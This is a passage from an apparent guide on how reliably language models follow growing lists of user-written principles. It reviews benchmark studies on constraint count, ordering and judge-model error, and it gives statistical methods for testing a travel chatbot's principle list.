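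In a programming test by the same researchers, some models followed a rule far less often once other rules were added. The test asked for short Python functions under as many as six style rules, one of which limited lines to 79 characters. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the line limit 99% of the time when it was the only rule, but 20% of the time with all six. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 97% to 2%. Such a drop isn't inevitable with these rules, since GPT-4o followed all six in 68% of its replies.

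The paper doesn't identify which other rule was responsible. One possibility is the rule that required the MIT License notice, a standard legal text. The longest line in its usual layout has 78 characters, and turning it into a Python comment adds two more. A model that reproduced this layout from memory would exceed the line-length limit by one character, although moving one word to the next line would satisfy both rules.

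An author who looked only at average adherence would mistake such a collapse for a moderate decline. With six rules, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still averaged 80%, even though it had almost stopped following one of them, because the other five averaged about 96%.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) concludes that the rate at which models follow every constraint collapses because many small losses multiply, not because certain pairs clash. The study gave 15 models between 1 and 12 compatible constraints, drawn from 36 types that programs could check. Each added constraint lowered the average adherence rate to about 92% of its previous value. Failures of different constraints in the same reply were barely correlated, with a mean of 0.067 across 601 pairs.

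The disagreement is partly about words. If adding a constraint lowers adherence to the others by 8%, that is interference as defined earlier, only spread evenly. Looking for correlated failures would also miss conflicts like the one involving the line-length rule. Suppose a model always includes the licence notice and therefore nearly always breaks the line limit. The two rules never fail together, so their failures show no correlation, even though following one causes the model to break the other. The conflict shows up only when someone measures adherence to the line-length rule with and without the licence rule.

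Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, came closer to that comparison. They tested 231 pairs of instructions and set aside 15 that no reply could satisfy. About 12% of the remaining 216 pairs failed significantly more often than the instructions' individual rates predict. For example, a model asked for exactly five bullet points and a section headed "Assumptions" never managed both. The 12% is rough, because it depends on the significance rule and lies just above the paper's own confidence interval of 4.6 to 11.6%. Still, some pairs seem to interfere strongly on top of the general decline. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, also attribute part of the decline over ten instructions to growing tension and conflict among the instructions, which they measure with a score.

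### How many rules models can follow

The tests with the most rules repeat one simple kind of rule. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, which asks a model to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 given keywords. The best of the 20 models tested included 68% of the keywords when given 500.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) lists three ways the models' adherence declined as instructions were added. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a threshold and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined at a roughly constant rate. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined exponentially, so their adherence fell fastest early on. If a model has a threshold, someone adding principles one at a time can't take thirty harmless additions as evidence that the next thirty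 will be harmless.

Newer models have scored above the 68% figure. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) describes a rerun of IFScale by Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems. Arize first reproduced the original curves on three of the old models. Current models scored 100% on 500 keywords, so Arize extended the test to a vocabulary of 10,000 words. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the keywords at nearly every list length up to 5,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop some at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000.

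GPT-5.5 was also the best model in Vasileva's test, but there it satisfied all the constraints less than half the time once there were seven. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six constraints, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. The results differ because the two tests used different kinds of rules. Including "customer" in a report hardly makes it harder to include "revenue", but Vasileva's constraints include a banned letter, an exact number of paragraphs and sentences that keep getting longer, which all affect the same few sentences. Adherence fell about twice as much per added constraint for constraints on structure as for constraints on words. Missing tags may also explain some of the low scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro put its answer inside the required tags only 47% of the time, and without tags the program scored everything the model had written.

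The number of rules is therefore a poor measure of how demanding a list is. Kutomanov criticizes earlier tests for relying on it and proposes a uniform unit, a rule that replaces one word with another in a meaningless text. In 2,958 requests, GPT-4o mini could follow about 37 or 38 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, and about 18 or 19 when words to replace made up as much of the text as possible. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and few principles are as simple as swapping one word for another, so the number is more useful for comparing models than for deciding how long a list can be.

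The most recent evidence on larger, mixed sets of rules comes from *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, July 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models with between 10 and 160 rules. These included required and forbidden words, length ranges and fixed opening sentences. By 80 rules, no model produced a perfect reply in any of four formats, regardless of where the rules appeared in the prompt.

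That result sounds worse than it is. Each model wrote 160 replies under 80 rules, 20 for each combination of format and placement. A bot that followed each rule 95% of the time, with independent failures, would follow all 80 in about 1.6% of replies, or two or three in 160. One would expect none from a bot only slightly worse. For a list this long, the all-followed rate is no longer informative, and the author needs the rate for each rule.

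Anand and Chattaraj report how often models followed individual instructions in lists of up to twenty. Average adherence fell from 96% with one instruction to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini with twenty. But the instructions were picked at random from a pool of 22 that included 15 contradictory pairs. A random list of twenty contains about 12 of those pairs, so no model could have scored 100%. A requirement to reply in JSON, a data format for software, is incompatible with nine of the other instructions, and a model that obeys it fails most of those nine. The 20% for GPT-5-mini reflects both conflict and interference, and may partly depend on which of the conflicting instructions the model followed.

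### Real instructions and long conversations

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses instructions that companies and developers wrote for AI agents instead of invented rules. It includes 707 instructions from 50 applications, averaging 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints each. The best model followed every constraint in 27.2% of cases. The model that followed the most individual constraints, o1-mini, followed 59.8% of them, and it followed every constraint in 26.9% of cases.

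Here the independence calculation errs in the opposite direction, predicting too few perfect results. With about 12 constraints at 60% each, it predicts that 0.2% of results will be perfect. The actual figure is over a hundred times higher because failures cluster. Models satisfied every constraint in some instructions and very few in others, and they almost never produced a perfect result when the instructions exceeded 6,000 words. A travel bot could show the same pattern if it followed all its principles for couples but few of them for families. Its overall adherence rates would not predict how often it follows every principle for either group, so the author would need to calculate each group's rate separately.

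About 43% of the benchmark's constraints were conditional. The stronger models followed 35 to 41% of these, compared with 55 to 60% of constraints stated plainly. To find out why, the researchers took conditional constraints that four models had failed, deleted the condition and ran the tasks again. More than 30% of the failures disappeared, which suggests that the models could do what the constraint required but hadn't detected that it applied. Although these models date from 2024 and early 2025, the distinction is still useful for a principle such as "If children are travelling, mention an activity for them", because the remedy may be to clarify the condition instead of making the demand more forceful.

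Adherence also falls as the conversation gets longer. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns, using constraints from real chats, such as "All responses must be snarky". From the first turn to the last, average accuracy fell by 26% with one constraint and by 38% with three. A turn counted as a success only if the reply satisfied every constraint in force, so the 38% is a fall in the all-followed rate. When the user added the three constraints one by one, accuracy fell by 63%, though this compares a first turn with one constraint to a last turn with three. Gemini was the best of the models, and its accuracy fell by up to 12% with one constraint, 25% with three from the start and 40% with three added gradually.

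The users in these conversations stated each constraint once, and later messages pushed it further back in the history. The model receives a principle list with every message, so the list can't recede in the same way. But it usually sits at the top of the prompt, and by the fiftieth turn a lot of text separates it from the latest message. We can't tell from this experiment whether adherence to principles declines as much as adherence to the constraints did.

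### How far the results apply to a chatbot's list

Most of these tests use rules that apply to every reply and that a program can check, but users' principles are often vague and conditional. Users' lists are also shorter, averaging fewer than seven principles in the studies of ConstitutionMaker and Trust Mediator. Results on 80 or 500 rules matter little for lists of that size and are more relevant to the much longer rule files for coding agents.

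*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests the setup most like an ordinary chatbot. It covers three tasks, including a travel adviser, with 20 plausible requirements for each, such as warning about the weather or mentioning transport options. When each requirement was specified on its own, adherence averaged 98.7%. With 19 in the prompt, it averaged 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B.

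The averages again hid some steep falls. Adherence fell by more than five points for 37.5% of the requirements. Some of these conflicted with other requirements, but many had no obvious conflict. Llama's adherence to a requirement to mention transport options fell by 63.9 points, and GPT-4o's adherence to one asking for analogies and examples fell by 81.3. Both models are now old, and the decline for current ones is probably smaller. As in Harada and colleagues' programming test, a few principles failed badly while most held up.

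Yang and colleagues also measured how often models met requirements that the prompt didn't mention. In 41.1% of cases, a model met the requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for conditional ones. A high adherence rate therefore doesn't prove that a principle has any effect. Principles that began as kudos are at particular risk of having none. To find out what a principle contributes, its author has to measure how often replies satisfy it when it isn't on the list.

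### Testing a list before and after an addition

Nobody else's benchmark contains the author's own principles, so the author has to test the actual list to get a reliable answer. The first step is to write conversations in which each principle applies, each ending with the message the bot has to answer. For principle 10, this might be a father asking what to do in Porto with two children. A conditional principle also needs conversations in which it doesn't apply, such as one with the couple on honeymoon, to catch the bot applying it to everyone. Qi and colleagues excluded untriggered conditions from their scores, so their results don't measure that mistake. A few of the conversations should be long.

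Next, the author decides what counts as following each principle, before seeing any replies. The options should include "doesn't apply". Suppose children appear in 10% of the test conversations and the bot mentions an activity for them in half of those. If the other 90% count as successes, principle 10 appears to have an adherence rate of 95%, when its true rate is 50%.

The author then generates replies with the old list and saves the results. After adding a principle, they generate replies to the same conversations with the new list and compare the adherence rates of all the existing principles. Putting the new principle at the bottom keeps the others in the same order, since position can also affect adherence. Each reply tests every principle that applies to it, so a single batch can cover tone, length and the children's activity.

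The number of replies depends on how small a fall the author wants to detect. For a fall from *p₁* to *p₂*, with a test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of noticing a real change, the number for each version is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₁* − *p₂*)².

For a fall from 95% to 80%, this gives 72 replies per version, and a slightly more exact formula gives about 75. Detecting the fall from 92% to 80% in the earlier example of interference would take about 130 per version, and detecting a fall from 95% to 90% would take more than 400.

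Ten replies are enough to detect only a large drop in adherence. If the bot used to follow a principle in every reply and now follows it in two out of ten, adherence has clearly fallen. A score of eight out of ten is much less informative, because a bot that follows the principle 95% of the time will still score eight or lower in about 9% of ten-reply tests.

The formula also holds only if every reply is a separate piece of evidence. Seventy-five replies to one father in Porto mostly measure how the bot treats that father. Anand and Chattaraj had this problem when testing whether rewriting a set of instructions changed adherence. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, treating every reply as independent gave a p-value of 0.03, low enough that the effect would usually count as real. When they accounted for many replies sharing the same set of instructions, it rose to 0.49. Writing many conversations and generating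 one or two replies to each is therefore better than writing a few and generating dozens for each.

Testing many principles at once produces false alarms. If an addition has no effect on any of twenty existing principles, twenty tests at the 5% level will flag one change on average, with a 64% chance of at least one. Half of these false alarms will look like improvements. An author can retest only the flagged principles on a fresh batch of replies. A false alarm has a 5% chance of recurring, so the expected number falls from one to 0.05.

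Results from a short list don't predict the effect of future additions well. Harada and colleagues fitted a curve to the all-followed rate using only the number of rules. Its average error in predicting the rate for ten rules was three percentage points when it was fitted to results for up to nine rules, and 15 points when it was fitted to results for up to five.

The author should keep the test conversations and rerun them whenever the provider changes the model, even if the list hasn't changed. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. After an update, adherence fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the requirements that the prompt left out, almost twice the share for those it stated. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce skimmable text. An author who had earlier deleted a principle about skimmability as redundant would have got fewer skimmable answers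 after the update, even without editing the list again.

### When the judge is wrong

A program can count words, but deciding whether a reply is warm takes a person or a judge model. Judge models can make enough mistakes to hide a decline in adherence as the list grows. Harada and colleagues scored the same replies with a program and with GPT-4o as the judge. With five rules, 57.4% of replies followed every rule according to the program, and 81.5% according to the judge. With ten rules, the figures were 21.3% and 65.7%. In both cases, the judge must have approved at least 56% of the replies that broke a rule.

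Other judges err towards strictness. Canaverde and colleagues tested four models as judges of whether replies followed a single constraint. The judge they chose, GPT-oss-120B, rejected 98.8% of the replies that broke the constraint but approved only 88.3% of those that followed it. These figures may misstate how well it would judge a real chatbot's replies, because the researchers made the test replies by telling a model to follow or break the constraint, and checked only some of them by hand. A deliberate violation is probably easier to spot than a reply that runs three words over the limit, and some of the replies meant to follow the constraint may have broken it.

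An author who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. Let *s* be the share of good replies that the judge approves and *f* the share of bad ones. Then

true adherence rate = (measured rate − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*).

With *s* = 0.883 and *f* = 0.007, as for GPT-oss-120B, a bot that follows a principle 95% of the time has a measured rate of 84%, which the formula corrects to 95%. To estimate *s* and *f*, the author has to label some good and bad replies by hand, ideally for each principle, since a judge that can recognise a list may be poor at recognising warmth. Programs need checking too. When Anand and Chattaraj audited theirs in a pilot, their changes reversed 8% of the verdicts.

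The number of principles a judge is given at once can also change its verdict. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six judge models check 500 exchanges between users and AI systems against 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, both with all the rules together and with one rule per request. In one exchange, a parent asked about giving melatonin to a ten-year-old, and the AI said to try it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule about regulated advice, but no major violations when given the whole set.

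Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules received significantly different verdicts in the two settings, and the judge was almost always more lenient when it saw the full set. Some of the largest shifts were for "Be warm" and "Be concise and conversational", which are rules a user might add. Requiring the judge to give a verdict on every rule in turn made three of the models more consistent but two less consistent. Training the judge and rewriting the rules both helped.

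The researchers also counted how often a judge's verdict on the whole set contradicted its verdicts on the individual rules. This happened in 10 to 30% of exchanges with two rules and 40 to 80% with all 57. Part of that growth comes from the larger number of checks. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1% of separate checks, 57 checks will produce at least one false report 44% of the time. Nobody has established the correct verdicts for these exchanges, and the lenient verdict may sometimes be right because another rule can legitimately excuse what looks like a violation on its own.

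The safest way to measure adherence rates is to ask the judge about one principle at a time, including any exceptions to it. A judge given "Stay under 60 words" without "except when listing suggestions" will wrongly reject longer replies that list suggestions.

The all-followed rate is harder to measure with a judge. Asking the judge about the whole list at once can make it lenient, but if it checks each principle separately, its false rejections accumulate. If a judge approves 88.3% of good replies on each of ten principles, and its errors are independent, it will approve a flawless reply on all ten only 29% of the time. For a short list, the author can correct most of these false rejections by reading the rejected replies and overturning wrong verdicts.

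## Choosing the order of the principles

When a tool adds each new principle at the bottom of the list, the oldest principle is also the first one the model reads. The model reads the whole list afresh for every reply and sees no dates, so a principle's age can matter only indirectly, for instance if the author's early principles were vaguer. An author who sees the travel bot ignore principle 1 may conclude that it forgets old principles, but two other explanations are more direct: principle 1 now stands nine places from the end of the list, and it competes with nine other principles.

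The author can separate these explanations by moving principle 1 to the bottom and leaving everything else unchanged. Suppose the bot followed it 95% of the time when the list had three principles and follows it 80% of the time now that the list has ten. If the rate returns to 95% at the bottom, position was the problem. If it stays at 80%, the cause is more likely the length of the list or one of the principles added since. The author can check this by cutting the list back to the original three. If the rate is still 80%, something outside the list has changed, perhaps the model.

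### Putting the hardest principles first

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested whether models do better when the constraints that are hardest for them come first. They combined 200 writing and language tasks with sets of seven compatible constraints, such as a reply language, a word count or a ban on commas. Each set appeared in 12 orders, which made 24,000 prompts. A program checked the replies.

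They measured how hard a type of constraint was by how often the model broke it across the whole experiment, so the ranking came from the model's behaviour and not from anyone's guess. They then scored each order by comparing its constraints two at a time:

order score = (pairs with the harder constraint first − pairs with the easier one first) ÷ all pairs.

The score is 1 when the constraints run from hardest to easiest and −1 when they run from easiest to hardest. Seven constraints make 21 pairs, so an order that puts the harder constraint first in 11 pairs and the easier one first in 10 scores about 0.05. If those counts are swapped, the score is about −0.05.

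LLaMA3-8B, a small open model from 2024, followed 53.3% of the constraints in the easiest-first order and 61.0% in the hardest-first order. The difference was about five points for Qwen2.5-7B. Order clearly affected the much larger LLaMA3-70B only when the researchers raised the number of constraints to nine. Even with the best order, LLaMA3-8B followed all seven constraints in 3.5% of replies, compared with 2.0% with the worst.

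The researchers also ran a version in which a user stated the task and then added the constraints one turn at a time. They scored only the final reply. The table shows how often LLaMA3-8B followed six of the eight types of constraint.

| Type of constraint | All at once, easiest first | All at once, hardest first | Turn by turn, easiest first | Turn by turn, hardest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply language | 28% | 67% | 64% | 71% |
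| No commas | 23% | 53% | 54% | 70% |
| Length | 28% | 30% | 63% | 44% |
| Format | 71% | 78% | 22% | 81% |
| Fixed ending or quotation marks | 63% | 57% | 11% | 73% |
| Postscript or placeholders | 81% | 75% | 17% | 87% |
| All eight types | 53% | 61% | 44% | 71% |

When the model received all the constraints at once, a few types produced most of the gain. Judging from the published percentages, rules about language and commas made up one in seven of the constraints but accounted for nearly two thirds of the net improvement. The easy constraints at the bottom of the table did slightly worse when they moved to the end. This would make sense if any constraint does better near the top and hard ones gain more from being there. But results for length, the hardest type, hardly changed, so putting the travel bot's 60-word limit first might achieve little.

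The turn-by-turn gain of 26 points probably has a different cause. The model rewrote its reply after each new constraint, and a rewrite can easily drop a postscript or a fixed ending. In the hardest-first order, the user asked for those last, so few later rewrites could drop them. The model receives a principle list all at once, so the eight-point gain is the relevant one for someone writing a list.

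To explain the effect, Zeng and colleagues estimated how much each constraint influenced the words of LLaMA3-8B's replies. A part of the prompt has more influence if deleting it would make the reply much less likely. They approximated this using gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. On samples of 200 prompts per order, the constraints had the most total influence in the hardest-first order. The exceptions were the constraints on endings and on added content, the same two types that the model followed less often in that order.

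The paper calls this influence the model's attention and suggests that it explains the better results. But a Spanish reply will depend more on the words "answer in Spanish" than an English reply that ignored them. The measure may therefore reflect whether the model followed a constraint without explaining why.

### Models that favour the beginning or the end

Other experiments compared positions without ranking the rules by difficulty. In *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked models to write a sentence containing every word on a list of 3 to 20 words. For each list length, they took 100 sets of words and shuffled each set 20 times, so that the same word appeared in different places.

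GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA2-13b included words from the beginning of the list more often, while LLaMA2-7b included words near the end more often. The two LLaMA2 models differ mainly in size, so an author can't infer which end of the list a model favours from another model in the same family. The direction for LLaMA3-8b is unclear, because the paper says that it favours late words but also describes its coverage falling from the first position to the last.

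In IFScale, the keyword test, the effect depends on the length of the list. Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate in the last third of the list by the error rate in the first third. According to Kutomanov's summary, this ratio was close to one with few instructions and peaked at 150 to 200 instructions, when models missed late keywords noticeably more often than early ones. The ratio then levelled out, and with the most instructions, models missed keywords throughout the list.

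A ratio can make a small effect look large. If a model misses 1% of the early keywords and 2% of the late ones, the ratio is two, but moving a keyword from the end to the beginning lowers its chance of being missed by only one percentage point. The peak was also found in models from 2025. Current models made no errors on 500 keywords in Arize's rerun, so any peak for them would have to occur with longer lists, far longer than someone would write for a chatbot.

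*SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used lists much closer in length to those users add to a chatbot. It gave 31 models programming tasks with five style instructions, such as a maximum line length or a documentation format. In single-turn generation, the model received all five instructions with the task. In multi-turn editing, it first wrote the code and then received one instruction per turn, and programs checked the final version.

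On 1,140 everyday programming tasks, the models' average adherence in single-turn generation was 76% for the first instruction, 72% for the third and 74% for the fifth. In multi-turn editing, it was 75% for the first instruction and 79% for the last. On programming-contest tasks, adherence did not clearly dip for the middle instructions, but it again tended to be highest for the first instruction in single-turn generation and for the last in multi-turn editing.

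Individual models varied more. In single-turn generation, GPT-4o followed the first instruction 79% of the time and each of the others 71% to 73% of the time. GPT-5's rate stayed between 81% and 83% for every position. In multi-turn editing, DeepSeek V3 followed the first instruction 62% of the time and the last 76% of the time, while GPT-5's rate again barely changed with position.

The two settings help explain why people disagree about whether models favour early or late instructions. Someone who corrects a bot during a conversation gives it one instruction at a time, and the bot tends to follow the latest one best. If the same corrections are put in a principle list, the model receives them all together and follows those at the top slightly better.

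### How much order matters for a short list

With short lists, order effects are often too small to detect. Elder and colleagues shuffled sets of up to ten instructions for 538 queries and found no consistent relationship across models between an instruction's position and how well it was followed. Instructions in the middle generally did no worse than those at the ends. Order may still have affected individual models. Li and colleagues found that one model can favour the beginning of a list and another the end, which would make the pattern across models inconsistent.

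The most careful recent test of longer lists was run on coding agents. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and checked the 16,050 functions they produced. The instruction file told the agent to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked". The agent never wrote this comment without the instruction, so every occurrence counted as adherence.

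McMillan varied the length of the instruction file from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the instruction, the number of instruction files, and whether another file contradicted the instruction. None of these had a detectable effect. A further analysis favoured no effect over some effect by roughly ten to one for length and nineteen to one for contradiction. It gave no such support for position or the number of files, so those two results show only that the study didn't find an effect.

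McMillan tested position in a file of 250 lines, with 50 sessions for each placement:

| Line of the instruction | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67.7% |
| 63 | 63.2% |
| 128 | 64.0% |
| 187 | 64.0% |
| 250 | 61.8% |

The estimated difference between the top and the bottom was 5.9 points, with a margin of error of about six points on either side. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no effect to an advantage of almost 12 points for the top. According to the paper, the design rules out effects of more than about six points, but that figure is only the margin of error. The margin also seems to treat functions from the same session as independent, which would make it too narrow.

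Other factors mattered more than position. The agent added the comment to 71% of functions when building an analytics page and to 45% when reorganising an existing sidebar. The odds that it would add the comment fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function it wrote in a session, although the pattern differed between tasks. The rule was trivial to follow, so position might matter more for a rule that takes some thought.

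Order still matters for at least one recent model. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) measured positional bias in Google's Gemma 4 under ten test conditions and reports a consistent preference for earlier items, though the largest effect was at least five times the smallest. Eliav also found that moving a whole set of rules between the system prompt and the user's message helped some models and hurt others.

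For a current model and a list of about ten compatible principles, order probably makes a difference of a few percentage points on average, which a user is unlikely to notice while chatting with the bot. Testing one's own list is still useful because one principle may be far more sensitive to order than the average. In Zeng and colleagues' test, for example, the rule about reply language gained 39 points.

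### Testing a list with rotations

Ten principles can appear in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders, so nobody can try them all. Ten rotations are enough to put every principle in every position once. The author starts with the current list, moves the top principle to the bottom to get the second order, and repeats the move until there are ten:

1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10

2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 1

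3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 1, 2

and so on. Moving principle 1 to the bottom, as in the test for a forgotten principle, gives the second of these orders.

The author generates replies to the same conversations under each order and records the adherence rates in a table with a row for each principle and a column for each position. The column averages show whether the bot follows principles more often in some positions than in others. Every principle appears once in every column, so an easy principle can't raise the average for one position alone. Each row shows whether adherence to that principle depends on its position. The author should average the principles' adherence rates instead of pooling all the replies, so that a principle that applies to everything doesn't outweigh one that applies only to families.

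Suppose that the author uses 60 conversations, which makes 600 replies, and that the bot follows each principle about 90% of the time. If every principle applied to every reply, each column would contain 600 verdicts, enough to detect a difference of about five points between two positions. Each cell for a single principle would contain only 60 verdicts, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more. Conditional principles have even fewer verdicts. If children appear in only six of the 60 conversations, the row for principle 10 will be mostly noise, and the author needs more conversations with families.

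Ten positions also make 45 pairs, and comparing them all can produce false alarms, so it is better to choose one comparison in advance, such as the first three positions against the last three. If a particular principle prompted the test, the author can make the same comparison for that principle's row alone.

Conflicts between principles should be settled before the test, because rotating the list hardly changes the relative order of neighbouring principles. Principle 2 comes before principle 3 in nine of the ten rotations, and after it only in the order that starts with principle 3. If the two conflict and the bot tends to follow whichever comes first, it will follow principle 2 nearly every time. Principle 3 will then look weak in almost every position in the table because of its place relative to principle 2.

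### What rotations miss

Rotations also keep most neighbouring principles together. Principle 8 (one question per reply) comes directly before principle 9 (dates, party size and diet) in every order except the one that starts with principle 9. If the bot asks its questions one at a time because these principles are adjacent, the rotations won't reveal it. The bot will follow both principles in nearly every order, and the author may later separate them without knowing the risk.

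A different set of ten orders, which statisticians call a Williams design, varies the neighbours at no extra cost. It starts with

1, 2, 10, 3, 9, 4, 8, 5, 7, 6.

The author makes each further order by adding one to every number in the previous order and replacing 11 with 1, so the second order begins 2, 3, 1, 4. Every principle still occupies every position once, and each now also comes directly after every other principle once. A helpful or harmful neighbour can therefore affect a principle in only one of the ten orders.

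This protects the comparison of positions from the influence of neighbours, but it doesn't identify which neighbours matter, because each pairing occurs only once. An author who suspects that principle 9 affects how often the bot follows principle 8 can test this directly by comparing a list that keeps them together with one that swaps principles 9 and 3. Principle 8 stays in the same position in both lists, so its position can't explain any change in how often the bot follows it. But principles 3 and 9 have both moved, so the author should repeat the comparison with a different swap before attributing the change to the neighbour.

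### When to adopt a tuned order

The order with the highest test score may not be the best. In the example with 600 replies, each order produces 600 verdicts, and chance alone would make its average adherence rate vary by about 1.2 points. Even if all ten orders were equally good, the highest of the ten would on average score almost two points above the true rate. The author should therefore compare the winning order with the original on conversations that were not used to choose it.

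A tuned order is worth adopting if the improvement holds up in that second test and concerns a principle that matters. Suppose the bot asks about allergies in 97% of the relevant replies when that principle is at the top of the list and 88% when it is in the middle. Moving it takes little effort and prevents failures that could hurt someone. The author should still check that the principles it displaced haven't lost more than it gained. A two-point rise in the average, spread over principles about tone and length, doesn't justify making the list harder to read.

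Unless another order clearly improves the results, it is better to group the principles by subject, because this makes the list easier to read whenever someone edits it. Grouping puts principles 6 and 7 side by side, which makes it easy to see that they are duplicates, and also brings together the two rules about how many places to suggest.

An author who adopts a tuned order should note the reason beside it so that the next person to edit the list doesn't undo it. They should also test the order again after changing the model. In Zhong and colleagues' single-turn test, GPT-4o favoured the first of five instructions by at least six points, while GPT-5 showed almost no preference, so an order tuned for GPT-4o could be pointless on GPT-5. The ranking by difficulty can change too, because it depends on which principles are hard for a particular model.

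The retest only has to compare the tuned order with the list grouped by subject, rather than repeat all ten orders, to show whether the tuning still helps. If it doesn't, the author can return to the grouped list, which is easier to read. If a principle does badly in every position, the author has to change something other than the order.

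## Keeping more principles in force

If the bot neglects a principle regardless of its position in the list, the list may be too demanding. Deleting a principle takes the least effort. The author can also, roughly in order of increasing effort, repeat the list, send only part of it, check each reply against it, or train the model to follow it.

### Deleting before engineering

The best evidence for deletion comes from coding agents' rule files. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, gave four agents 438 programming tasks, with and without such files. The files did not significantly change how many tasks the agents completed, but raised the cost by over 20% on average. The agents acted on their instructions. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more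 files when they had a rule file.

Mason quotes the study as concluding that "unnecessary requirements make tasks harder." In the revised version, this is a hypothesis based on the finding that models wrote more reasoning when they had a file. With the developers' own files, GPT-5.2 wrote 20% more reasoning and GPT-5.1 mini wrote 2% more. The researchers advise developers to include only instructions that the agent needs and can't find in the project's existing documentation.

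*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no detectable effect on correctness in 288 runs with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, though a study this small would miss a 30-point difference over 40% of the time. One file did include the fact that the project's full test suite took over 20 minutes, which the agent couldn't easily guess. Claude Code ran the whole suite 3.67 times per run without the file and 2.44 times with it.

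Both studies measured finished work, so they don't show that deleting one rule makes an agent follow the others better, but the tests of growing lists suggest that it often would. On a chatbot, the first candidates for deletion are principles the bot follows equally well without being told, though the author should keep a copy in case the next model needs them.

### Repeating the list near the end of the prompt

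In a long conversation, the software can keep the principles close to the latest message by inserting a second copy of the list after it.

*MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 71 conversations about images, with 990 turns in total. Between questions, the user added up to six lasting instructions, such as starting every sentence with the letter S. Programs checked the replies. The researchers then ran the conversations again with all the instructions given so far repeated at the end of the prompt.

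| Model | Instructions followed, original prompt | Instructions followed, with repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.3% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 85.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.1% | 97.4% |

The paper reports an average gain of 22.3 percentage points. Replies also became more consistent. The researchers generated four replies per turn, and the share of turns on which all four followed every instruction rose from 16% to 43%.

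A chatbot's principle list would probably gain less from being repeated at the end. The instructions in these conversations were scattered over many turns, so the copy at the end also gathered them in one place, where a principle list already is. Lavrenko's medical questions are closer to the chatbot's case, and a second copy after the question added only about four points.

A shorter option is a reminder that points back to the rules. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave three models a formatting rule together with another task, such as a trivia question or an arithmetic problem. The models followed the rule 67% to 88% of the time. This rose to 90% to 100% when the prompt put the rule under a heading marked "important" and ended with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions above.

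Much of that improvement may have come from giving the models less to do rather than from the reminder. The original prompts also contained a writing task, such as an essay, which the prompts with the reminder left out. Without that task, replies to single questions were about half as long.

Mittal's experiment with several rules at once is a cleaner test because the prompts were meant to differ only in the reminder. The reminder raised the share of replies that followed every rule by an average of 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.7 for DeepSeek-V3.1. In some conditions the share fell, once from 70% to 40%, but each condition had only ten prompts, so that drop was a difference of three replies. Mittal suggests a separate reminder for each rule, which the study didn't test. For a list of ten short principles, repeating the whole list takes little more space than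 separate reminders and has better evidence.

Making rules more prominent may distract the model from the question. In Mittal's study, o4-mini solved 93.3% of single arithmetic problems with no formatting rule and 85.9% with a rule and a reminder. The paper highlights a larger fall, from 93% to 27%, but this compares one problem without a rule to three problems with a rule. An author who adds a second copy of the list should check both that the bot follows the principles and that its travel advice is still good.

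### Sending only the principles that apply

Software can also shorten the list for each reply. A selector, which may be a program or another model, checks the conditions and puts only the principles that apply into the prompt. The travel bot would receive principle 10 once the traveller had mentioned children, and principle 3 when they wanted a single pick. Claude Code's rules for particular file paths work this way. Matching a file path is straightforward, but a selector for principle 10 has to work out whether "the five of us" includes any children.

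Selection can also help the model identify when a principle applies, which models in *AGENTIF* often failed to do. If the selector has already determined that children are travelling, it can send "Mention an activity for the children" without the condition, so the model doesn't have to check it.

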